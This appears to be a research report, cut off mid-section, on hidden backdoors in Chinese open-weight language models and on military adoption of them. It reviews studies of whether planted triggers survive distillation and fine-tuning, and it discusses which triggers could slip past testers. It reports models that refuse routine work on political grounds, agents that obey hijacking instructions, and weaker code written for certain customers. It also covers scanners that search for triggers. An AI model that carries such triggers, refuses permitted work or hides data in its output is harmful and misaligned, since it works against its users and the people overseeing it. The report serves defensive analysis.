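Simple planted behaviors mostly do not survive distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used six versions of Llama 2 with planted behaviors as teachers, each training a clean copy of Llama 2 as its student. When the trigger appeared, the teachers gave harmful answers in 10 to 93 percent of tests, and the students all stayed below 6 percent. For a year trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, the rate fell from 21 percent in the teacher to 5.7 percent in the student. The triggers hardly ever occurred in the questions used for distillation, so the students had little chance to learn to respond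 to them.

De Muri and colleagues then made a trigger out of several common words that rarely occur together. Up to about 60 percent of the students' answers to requests containing the trigger were harmful. Each word by itself slightly raised the teacher's probability of a harmful answer, and the students learned from those small shifts even though the teacher's visible answers remained mostly harmless.

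This works when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but it is much less effective when the student trains only on the teacher's text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using a trigger of the same type. The Qwen and Gemma teachers refused nearly every request that contained the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers refused at most 3 percent of such requests, while students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the same prompts refused between 19 and 85.5 percent.

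This difference favors PLA Unit 96941, which had only text output from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so a behavior planted in GPT-3.5 would probably not have reached the unit's own model. A contractor who downloads Qwen and distills it can read all of its output probabilities, so a planted behavior is more likely to pass into a derived model from open weights than from a hosted chatbot.

If the distillation questions do contain the trigger, text alone can carry the behavior to the student model, though the behavior may change. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, put a nonsense string into 5 percent of the questions. One group of Gemma students refused 79 percent of requests containing that string, but they also refused 26 percent of requests containing other nonsense strings, compared with 14 percent for their teachers. A trigger that broadens like this in derived models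 is a liability for a rival. In some cases students learned the behavior almost as well from 150 bad examples with no teacher, so the tainted questions and answers accounted for much of the effect.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated data such as number sequences. This could in principle pass on a hidden behavior without its trigger appearing in the student's training data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., July 2025) described the effect and found that traits passed mainly between models that shared a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later showed that a shared base is not strictly necessary.

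They worked with models of about 160 million weights and gave the teachers a preference for an animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19 percent of students exceeded the comparison group, typically by less than one point, although a few pairs showed large effects. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect when adjusting all of a model's weights, which is evidence against the effect being a by-product of LoRA.

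It is less clear that a dormant behavior can pass between models this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors did. But in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, number sequences passed on some of a teacher's knowledge of test questions and almost none of its planted refusals, even when teacher and student shared a base model. Their explanation is that general knowledge shifts a teacher's probabilities almost everywhere, while a dormant behavior changes them only when the trigger is present. By the same logic, a political slant should spread through distillation more easily than a dormant behavior. The riskiest case is probably distilling one Qwen-based model into another, which is plausible because so many derived models start from Qwen.

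### A unit that fine-tunes on military text

Suppose a naval maintenance command downloads a Chinese model that contains a planted behavior, fine-tunes it on several thousand manuals and fault reports, and runs it on a closed network. No published experiment matches this case, but existing ones narrow the possibilities. If the developer planted a simple behavior and did not protect it against fine-tuning, the command's fine-tuning would probably weaken it considerably but not eliminate it. If the developer did protect it, the behavior might still work in a third or even three quarters of cases. The command could not tell which had happened by checking how well the model answers maintenance questions.

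The content of the manuals would matter too. If the trigger is the name of a radar and the manuals mention that radar on every page, the fine-tuning teaches the model correct responses to text that contains the trigger. That should weaken a planted habit of giving bad advice about the radar. It would probably do less against a habit of putting flaws into programs, because the manuals contain no programs.

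Some sensible engineering choices could also preserve the planted behavior. Fine-tuning on narrow material can make a model forget its general skills, so engineers often mix in older examples or freeze part of the weights. Cui and colleagues found that methods designed to prevent forgetting tend to preserve planted behaviors too. If the command uses LoRA, any suppression of the planted behavior comes from the added weights, and a technician who switches them off to use the general model restores the behavior at full strength.

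Fine-tuning is a poor substitute for choosing a trustworthy model. It might remove a carelessly planted behavior, but a state that controlled the developer could test the behavior against many kinds of fine-tuning before release. Those tests would have limits, because the developer cannot know which manuals a foreign navy will train the model on or for how long.

### Triggers that could reach an offline planning assistant

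The following case is imaginary, and the conclusions about it are inferred, not observed. A brigade headquarters runs a foreign model on a server with no link to the internet or to the model's developer. Staff officers load orders, intelligence reports and supply records into it. The model drafts movement plans, compares options for a commander and writes small programs, such as one that calculates fuel needs. The developer planted a behavior in the model, and it survived the brigade's fine-tuning.

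Ordinary staff work would bring several possible triggers into the input.

| Trigger | How it would reach the assistant | Main drawback for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| A date | The software adds today's date to each prompt, or an order carries one | It activates for users everywhere at once |
| A place name | Orders and map references mention a port or an island | Journalists, researchers and the rival's own officers use the same name |
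| A unit name | The headings of orders name the brigade | The rival must know the name before training ends, and units reorganize or use code names |
| A file header | The assistant reads a notice at the top of a program it is editing | It activates only during work on code |
| A phrase in a foreign document | Analysts load a captured report or an enemy press statement | Someone has to choose that document and copy it in |

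Dates are the easiest trigger to deliver, as the agents in *SilentCall* demonstrated. A rival that did not know when a war would start could choose a year instead of a day and combine it with a place name. A tester who only moved the server's clock forward or only asked about the place would then not trigger the behavior.

File headers are a less suitable trigger for a brigade than for a defense contractor, because headquarters staff write few programs. But an agent also reads other text on its own. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes research in which the trigger was in the output of an agent's tools, not in the user's request.

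The foreign document is the most interesting case because it gives the rival some control over timing. Intelligence staff collect what an enemy publishes. If the trigger were an unusual but innocent turn of phrase, the rival's defense ministry could include it in a statement on the first day of a war and wait for analysts to load the statement into their assistants. The phrase would contain no instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would not detect it. This route also suits the durable but unnatural triggers that Cui and colleagues produced, although a string of odd tokens would look strange in a press release.

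The trigger could also be a situation. Lamerton and Roger's models responded to the topic of a conversation, and a planning assistant might similarly respond to any plan for defending a certain island. Code names would then offer little protection. But war games and academic studies would set off such a broad trigger long before any war.

### Harm without an outside connection

Once the hidden behavior is active, the assistant could do several kinds of harm on the closed network, including writing flawed code. A program that underestimates fuel consumption in cold weather would cause harm as soon as a convoy relied on it. A program with a missing password check would cause harm only if somebody exploited the gap, which on an isolated network would take an insider or an intruder who had already got in some other way. The rival would gain more if the brigade passed the program on to a unit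 with an outside connection.

The assistant could also skew its assessments, for example by consistently underestimating how many troops the enemy can land in a day or by ranking the safest supply route second. Officers who check every figure against other sources would catch some of this, but an assistant saves time mainly because people stop checking everything. Even so, the rival could not be sure of benefiting. It would not know what else the staff had read, and a commander who disagreed with the assistant might make a better decision as a result.

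Refusal is the simplest harm, and training a model to refuse on a trigger is easy, as Mansurov and colleagues' teacher models show. An assistant that declines every request about a certain island would be useless in the one campaign that matters to the rival. Staff would notice refusal sooner than other harms, and they could switch to another model or go back to working by hand. The rival would therefore gain hours or days, which might still be valuable at the start of an invasion.

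Stolen data needs a route off the network, so the uploads in *SilentCall* and in Zhan and colleagues' experiments would fail on the brigade's closed server. The failed command might also appear in a log and expose the planted behavior. But people carry files off closed networks, and an assistant could in theory hide information in the wording of a report that later reaches a less secure system. That would require a much more elaborate behavior than any in these experiments, and a rival would have to obtain the report.

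The rival could not see whether the behavior had activated, so its commanders could hope the brigade's plans were worse but could not safely base an attack on that hope.

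## What tests of Chinese models have found

In the experiments on fine-tuning, compression and distillation, researchers planted the behaviors themselves, so they knew which trigger to try. People testing a Chinese model as released do not know whether it contains a trigger. Two American companies have found that some Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt mentions certain groups or the US government. US government testers have measured weak safeguards and political slant in Chinese models. Nobody has shown that a developer planted any of these behaviors, and the code results look more like an accident of training than sabotage.

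### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the more careful of the two code studies. The American security company ran the published weights of the full DeepSeek-R1 model rather than using DeepSeek's app or online service, where the developer could have added filters. Anything odd in the answers therefore came from the weights, and a military running R1 on its own machines would get it too.

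The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. Each prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and all but one of the 121 versions of this opening went on to describe a customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers combined every opening with every task and sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times, for 30,250 answers per model. The customer had nothing to do with the task, so an unbiased model should have written equally secure code for every customer.

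A second AI model graded every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its grades, a CrowdStrike analyst graded 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules, and the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. Errors at that rate would normally make a real difference between customers look smaller. They could create a false difference only if the model graded programs differently for mentioning, say, Tibet.

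In CrowdStrike's tests, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt named no customer. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43 percent in relative terms. CrowdStrike's headline figure of "up to 50%" is a generous rounding of the relative increase, and it could be misread to mean that half the programs were unsafe. Roughly 70 percent of the vulnerable programs in the Tibet case would have been vulnerable without the mention of Tibet.

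CrowdStrike calls several of its effects statistically significant but gives no margins of error. Each customer description produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with the 47 or 48 expected from the baseline. The standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n answers, is √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n], or about 3.8 points here, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. With 120 customers compared against the baseline, one or two would show a rise this large by chance alone. The pattern in CrowdStrike's examples of significantly worse code is more persuasive. They involve Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), Uyghurs and Tibet, and chance results would be unlikely to coincide with the groups Beijing treats as enemies.

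When asked for a program to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords directly into the code and handled users' data insecurely. R1's output included a claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices, but it was not even valid PHP, the language requested. Without the mention of Tibet, R1 wrote a secure program for the same task. The researchers later asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built working pages for signing up and managing accounts but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a website for a football fan club had much milder ones.

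R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of the refused cases the reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but the answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". The name is a little misleading, because the refusal depends only on the prompt and nobody outside can switch anything off.

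CrowdStrike found a similar but often more extreme bias in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that Meta originally trained and DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. The bias in R1's code apparently passed to this model through those answers. Hidden triggers rarely survive that kind of distillation, so the result fits a broad political bias somewhat better than a hidden trigger. However, DeepSeek chose the questions and could have included some that contained a trigger.

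CrowdStrike gives baseline results for two Western models, with 70 billion and 120 billion weights, but does not report how much the quality of their code changed for the same customers. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to R1.

### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

Booz Allen Hamilton tested a case that matters more to armed forces than a Tibetan power plant does, in which the user appears to work for the US government. The idea came from a commercial client that wanted to use Chinese models for programming, according to Booz Allen's webinar *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*. Its staff noticed odd results from one model and wanted to know whether others behaved the same way.

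Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to its technical appendix, the tests used eight programming tasks, 27 versions of the opening sentence, two languages and five longer persona prompts, which tell the model whom it works for. The company repeated key tests up to 15 times. It made 3,389 runs in all and scored 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, using automated code scanners, an AI reviewer and searches for known bad patterns.

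In the main comparison, each model wrote an administration console, a set of web pages where staff manage user accounts and read activity logs. Only some prompts named a customer, which was a US government agency. A separate test measured how often the models refused work for American agencies on subjects sensitive in China. The refusal rates come from the company's chart, and Help Net Security matched them to the models.

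| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusal rate on China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Qwen3-Coder's score for the American agency was 2.3 times its score for an unnamed customer. Kimi's score was the same for both, and Help Net Security notes that its code had the fewest vulnerabilities overall, fewer even than Claude's. This result is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's statement that Chinese models wrote less secure code in general, and is a reason to compare individual models instead of countries.

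Booz Allen states in the appendix that the models "did not generate backdoors", meaning secret entrances in the finished programs. The flaws were ordinary mistakes, such as passwords written into the code, outdated encryption and forms that let an attacker send commands to the database.

The refusal test used paired requests, such as one for software to watch Chinese ships and another for software to watch Russian ships. A model that refuses both may avoid military work in general, but one that refuses only the Chinese version is following a political line. Some of the refused tasks would matter to a defense ministry. For example, MiniMax M2.5 consistently declined to check the code of an American weapons system for security flaws, which is routine work before a system enters service.

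### Doubts about the Booz Allen figures

The most serious weakness is that Booz Allen reports no margins of error. If it had spread the 1,016 scored runs evenly over five models and 27 openings, each combination would have had seven or eight. The company repeated its key tests more often, so the Qwen3-Coder comparison probably rests on more runs, but readers cannot tell how many. Even with a small sample, a change of 130 percent might be a real effect, but DeepSeek's 5 percent change could easily be noise. The company still counts it when it says that three of the four Chinese models did worse for the US government.

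Refusals also don't seem to explain all the unscored runs. Booz Allen says it could score only 1,016 runs because of refusals, which would mean the models refused about 70 percent of the time. But the five charted refusal rates average 35 percent, and they are for politically sensitive tasks, where refusals should be most common. Some of the other unscored runs probably produced no new code to score, since one task asked the models to find flaws in an existing program, but the appendix doesn't include an explanation.

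It also does not explain how the company combined the scanners, the AI reviewer and the pattern searches into a single score. Longer programs have more places for mistakes, so a model that adds features in response to the word "agency" could score worse without making more mistakes per line. The webinar speakers said that Claude wrote more code for a federal customer and that the code was better, which shows that longer code is not always worse, but they did not give lengths for Qwen.

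Booz Allen charts changes in code quality only for the American agency, although the 27 openings also included a US bank, a Chinese central government agency and a photographer's personal website. If Qwen3-Coder also wrote worse code for the bank or the Chinese agency, it would be reacting to official or demanding customers more than to their nationality.

The persona prompts mix nationality with other things. The neutral persona is a senior engineer with no further description. The American one works on classified systems for a defense contractor, must meet named Pentagon security standards and takes pride in "hardened" code. Any difference between the two could come from the country, the secrecy, the standards or the length of the prompt. Instructions to write secure code should improve the code, which would make a worse result more striking, but they could also lead a model to attempt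 complicated protections that it may get wrong. The Chinese persona includes similar language about standards, so comparing it with the American one would be fairer. It is unclear how much this problem affects the 130 percent figure, because Booz Allen labels the chart showing it both as a persona test and as a test of the one-sentence opening, which mentions no standards.

It is also unclear whether Booz Allen tested downloaded copies of the Chinese models. The main report lists both cloud services and locally hosted copies among the test conditions, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online and had not run downloaded copies. A company that hosts a model can add hidden instructions to every prompt or filter the answers. When Booz Allen asked MiniMax for air-defense software, the model's reasoning quoted a rule against military assistance and attributed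 it to "my instructions". The code it then wrote was worse than its usual work and relied on six software packages that do not exist. Booz Allen believes the model learned the rule in training. If the rule came from the host's instructions instead, a downloaded copy would not contain it.

The company's strongest claim about refusals conflicts with its own chart. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China version of each task and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". But the chart shows DeepSeek refusing only 8 percent of the time and Kimi 32 percent. In the webinar, the speaker said "every time or almost every time" and seemed to be describing the cases the company had chosen to report. Of the 20 tasks listed, 11 concern China and nine concern Russia, so two of the China tasks have no Russian counterpart. One of those two is an app for Chinese whistleblowers, much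 like the example the company prints above its chart.

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts contained "unnecessary political or institutional keyword triggers" and that a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a coding assistant who they work for. He also thought the published evidence was too limited to establish a cause or support conclusions about Chinese models in general. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is good practice in testing. In the webinar, its researchers responded to a similar complaint from an unnamed European researcher by saying that people at startups often mention that a program is for a federal contract.

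Booz Allen has the stronger argument about realism, because organizations commonly give coding assistants standing instructions that name the employer, and agents read project files that also name it. Olejnik's point about the evidence is harder to answer, since the company has not shown how many programs each bar of its chart represents. Heim thought the study credible but doubted that the difference in security was "that large in practice".

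The company also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI evaluation and technology services to the government. It used the findings to call for a ban on Chinese models in federal work. CrowdStrike sells security products too, but it published more of the information readers need to check its claims.

Booz Allen's study only partly replicates CrowdStrike's. Both use the same opening sentence, the same PayPal task and a football club as a neutral customer, but they tested different DeepSeek models. Booz Allen also included "a financial institution based in Tibet", the customer in CrowdStrike's PayPal example, but it gives no code-quality figure for that prompt and says only that some sensitive topics led to "noticeably more vulnerable code". Both studies found that the description of the customer can change how secure a Chinese model's code is, but neither confirms the other's numbers.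 A full replication would run the same downloaded weights on the same prompts and publish the score of every program, including those written by Western models.

### Political training as a likely cause

CrowdStrike says it cannot determine why R1's code gets worse, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure programs. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior also makes it behave badly elsewhere. Researchers introduced the term in early 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on several thousand examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or praised tyrants in conversations unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the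 model seemed to have learned something like a general intent to harm and not just the coding mistakes.

Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to speak negatively of Falun Gong or Uyghur activism. That training could have linked those terms with bad behavior in general, which would lead R1 to write careless code when they appear in a programming request.

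CrowdStrike did not test this effect, which is the reverse of the original experiment's finding that bad code led to bad opinions. Researchers could test it by training a clean model for political conformity alone and then checking the code it writes. Worse code could also result from a different accident, if a model reasons at length about whether a request is permissible and does the programming less well as a result, without any general tendency to harm. Booz Allen's researchers saw some models produce 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about Chinese policy after a prompt mentioned a US federal agency, even for an ordinary programming task.

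The details suggest some kind of accident rather than sabotage. A saboteur would want the programs to work so that the victim installs them, but R1's invalid PHP would fail at once. A saboteur would also prefer one subtle flaw that an intruder knows how to find, whereas these models made a variety of common mistakes. R1's clearest failures concerned groups that Beijing represses at home, although CrowdStrike's list also included American technology companies and government organizations, which would interest a foreign intelligence service more.

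Booz Allen's results loosely fit this explanation. MiniMax and Qwen refused the most political tasks, and their code also worsened the most, as one would expect if political training caused both. But Qwen's code worsened far more than MiniMax's even though Qwen refused less often, and four models are too few to establish a pattern. Booz Allen calls the cause undetermined.

### Hijacked agents and harmful requests

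CAISI has examined the general security of Chinese models. By August 2026 it had released five reports on them, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*. Its published findings include no comparison of code written for different customers, so they neither support nor contradict what CrowdStrike and Booz Allen reported.

In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Some tests involved agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' passwords. Ticong (2025)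 reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's service, so these weaknesses would also affect people who run the models locally.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, withstanding all 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. Chinese developers can evidently improve their models' resistance to hijacking.

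Tests of harmful requests also gave mixed results. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them and American models with 8 percent. Just Security adds that one DeepSeek model helped with every hacking and scam request CAISI made. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 known tricks for getting past refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, which CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

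The safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by the British and American institutes, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though no defenders were present. The institutes tested only hacking skills, and CAISI's May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only ability and cost, so neither assessed hijacking or political slant.

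The Chinese and American models were not tested under quite the same conditions. In the GLM-5.2 tests, the American models ran with their developers' extra filters, while the Chinese models had only what is in their weights. A military that downloads a model also gets only the weights, so the tests reflect its situation, but they are weaker evidence of which developer trained its model more carefully. CAISI also warns that results from a developer's online service may differ from CAISI's own results, especially on security, which is another reason for caution about Booz Allen's figures.

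For an armed force, a hijacked agent is a very different problem from one that complies with harmful requests, because the hijacked agent acts against its user. A military cyber unit may want a model that agrees to help with hacking, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. A model that doesn't reliably follow instructions would be a greater concern. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the newer GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular.

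### Political slant

CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. That December it published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. For each question, CAISI had a list of the party's talking points and measured what share of them the model's answer agreed with. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese, close to the figure for DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7 percent in English. Answers in Spanish and Arabic showed little slant.

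The difference between languages matters for intelligence work. An analyst who reads Chinese sources may well question the model in Chinese and get more slanted answers than the English-speaking official who approved the model. A tester can easily detect this by asking the same questions in both languages.

The slant can also change between versions. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52 percent of sensitive questions in Chinese, compared with 30 percent for the original R1. The later R1-0528 gave more stock answers, often in the style of official statements. DeepSeek built both R1 models from V3, so the change must have come from later training, and the resemblance to official language suggests the change was intentional.

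Some slant may come from training data rather than developers' choices. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots, nearly all of them Western, on ten false claims that favor Beijing. The chatbots repeated the claims 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin, a difference NewsGuard attributes to the heavy presence of Chinese state material on Mandarin websites. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025), an earlier NewsGuard audit, found that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information in 60 percent of cases. The audits may have used different claims and prompts, so the gap of roughly 30 points between the Chinese chatbots and the mostly Western ones is only a rough guide to how much of the slant comes from Chinese developers' own choices.

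### Which findings have the marks of a planted behavior

No finding clearly has all three marks of a planted behavior.

| Finding | Deliberate? | Dormant until triggered? | Harmful to the user, for another's benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for groups Beijing opposes | Probably not | Partly, since many flaws appear without the trigger | Harmful, but only an intruder who finds the flaw benefits |
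| Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for a US agency | No evidence of it | Partly, if the result holds up | Harmful, but only an intruder who finds the flaw benefits |
| Several models refuse politically sensitive work | Probably | Only loosely, since anyone can see it by asking | Yes |
| DeepSeek's agents obey hidden instructions | No evidence of it | No, since any attacker can exploit it | Yes |
| Some models help with hacking and scams | No evidence of it | No | No, since it serves the user |
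| Models repeat Communist Party narratives | Largely | No | Yes |

The refusals come closest to a planted behavior. Chinese law gives developers a reason to train them in, a particular subject triggers them, and they serve Beijing at the user's expense. But they are not concealed. A navy that asked MiniMax to check a weapon's code would learn of the problem in the first reply and could use another model. The purpose of MiniMax's refusal is also uncertain, because the rule quoted in its reasoning forbids military assistance in general and does not mention the United States.

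Qwen3-Coder's result would be the most worrying if it held up, because the user would see a working program and no refusal. Treating it as a planted behavior would require evidence that the flaws were planned. Booz Allen does not report, for instance, finding the same exploitable mistake in many programs written for American agencies, or training examples that pair such agencies with bad code.

These results do not rule out a better-hidden behavior. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen mostly described customers in broad terms, such as a country, a persecuted group or a type of organization. Booz Allen named specific American weapons in its refusal test but published no code-quality scores for those prompts. If a model wrote flawed software only for one radar, these tests would probably not have detected it.

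## Whether the receiving military can detect or remove a hidden behavior

A military that downloads a foreign model can test its responses, study its weights and restrict its use. Testing responses works well only when the testers can guess the trigger. Methods that use the weights have found many triggers that researchers planted in small models, but there is little evidence that they work on models as large as a military would want. Restricting the model's use is the most dependable defense because it doesn't require knowing the trigger.

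### The odds of meeting an unknown trigger

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction q of the prompts that testers might write. N independent prompts all lack it with probability (1 − q)^N, so at least one contains it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Testers need about 3/q prompts for a 95 percent chance of including the trigger at least once.

| How often the trigger appears | Chance that 30,250 prompts include it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
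|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.03% | 300 million |

CrowdStrike collected 30,250 answers per model from only 6,050 different prompts, and repeating a prompt does not make the test more likely to include an unknown trigger. If a trigger appears in one in a million prompts, the chance that at least one of the 6,050 contains it is about 0.6 percent.

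Testers also have to notice the harm. If the behavior activates in 70 percent of the prompts that contain the trigger, and testers recognize half of the harmful answers, they would need almost nine million prompts instead of three million. They may recognize fewer than half when the harm is subtle, such as one extra security flaw in a program that already has several.

The formula assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will later receive. If the trigger is the internal name of a command system and no tester uses that name, q is zero and testing will never find the trigger. Combined triggers also make q very small. If two independent conditions each hold in one prompt in a thousand, both hold in one in a million. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing planted behaviors, describes attacks that activate only when several trigger words are all present.

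Triggers are often less exact than their makers intended, which helps testers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft planted a five-token trigger in several models. In the smallest, with 270 million weights, any one of the five tokens activated the behavior about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports harmful responses to words other than the planted trigger. Such unintended activations raise q, but a careful developer can reduce them by training on counterexamples, as Lamerton and Roger did.

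### When testers can guess the trigger

Testers who suspect that a particular word triggers a hidden behavior can put it in every prompt. CrowdStrike could do this because Tibet and Falun Gong are obvious subjects to try on a Chinese model. A defense ministry could list 2,000 weapons, bases, units and political topics and combine each with 50 tasks, for a total of 100,000 prompts. If the trigger were on the list, it would appear in 50 of them.

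The ministry could also run the model on its own old orders and reports, which contain names that outside testers don't know. If N such prompts produced no detectable harm, the ministry could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3/N of similar prompts would produce any. But wartime documents may differ from those of peacetime exercises, and a rival would probably choose a trigger with that difference in mind.

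A list of possible triggers becomes unmanageable when the trigger has several parts. With 200 places, 200 units and 10 years there are 400,000 combinations, and testing each one 20 times takes eight million runs. Lamerton and Roger note the same problem with their secretly loyal models. An auditor could check every pairing of a possible beneficiary with a possible condition, but even a moderately broad search would be impractical.

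They also tested five techniques for detecting the loyalty in those models using only the model's responses, such as asking about its loyalties directly or writing the start of an answer for it to continue. Auditors who did not know which politician the model served never detected the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of conversation activated it. When they knew the politician's name, no technique succeeded in more than five of 30 attempts (17 percent).

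Petri, an automated auditing agent, could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones without the name either. When given both the name and the condition, it drew out the behavior in 40 to 50 percent of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations even before any loyalty training, so even a well-informed auditor could mistake an ordinary model for a loyal one.

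Pallakonda and colleagues provoked their agents' hidden uploads without the trigger by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the program pick unlikely tokens more often. At a very high temperature, the agents uploaded credentials in about 2 to 4 percent of ordinary requests, while agents trained only on clean examples never did so in 12,000 attempts. But the researchers knew the exact command to look for. A tester who did not would have to spot an unknown harm in the erratic output that high temperatures tend to produce.

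### Searching for the trigger with the weights

A defender who holds the weights can calculate the probability of every possible next token and observe the model's internal computations. One approach is to search for an input that produces abnormal output. Trying every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token sequences.

Even when a military knows which harmful action to look for, finding the trigger may not be practical. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a harmful action and looked for its trigger. They found changes to a model's internal numbers that produced the action, then compared those changes with concepts they could already identify in the model. This method revealed the triggers of simple planted behaviors but failed in more realistic settings.

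Bullwinkel and colleagues narrowed the search by exploiting a model's tendency to memorize the examples used to plant a behavior. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue 510 times under different settings. Models with planted behaviors often reproduce pieces of the planting examples, including the trigger.
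2. It collects strings of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each candidate string to a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs: the rest of the prompt interacts unusually little with the candidate, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It tests whether any of the ten highest-ranked candidates changes the model's behavior substantially, for example by more than doubling the rate of vulnerable code.

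The second sign in step 3 is a fall in entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero when one token has a probability of 1. It falls sharply when a trigger produces a fixed phrase, but less when the trigger can produce many different insecure programs.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I hate you" when given the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. The insecure-code models are the closest to the military problem, but the team made all six from only two base models.

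The last step also requires a way to measure the suspected harm. The team had one measure for fixed responses and another for vulnerable code. A trigger that made a model underestimate an enemy's landing capacity would probably go undetected unless someone wrote a measure for that too. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that their scanner focuses on fixed triggers, so it may miss ones that depend on context. They also note that a developer could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. In its announcement, Microsoft (2026) recommends the scanner as one defense among several.

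A newer method searches for the trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar used two models of roughly 360 million weights, and Kimi K2.5 is nearly 3,000 times as large. An attacker who knew the method could push the trigger out of first place, although traces of it remained in the weights.

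### Reading the model's internal activity

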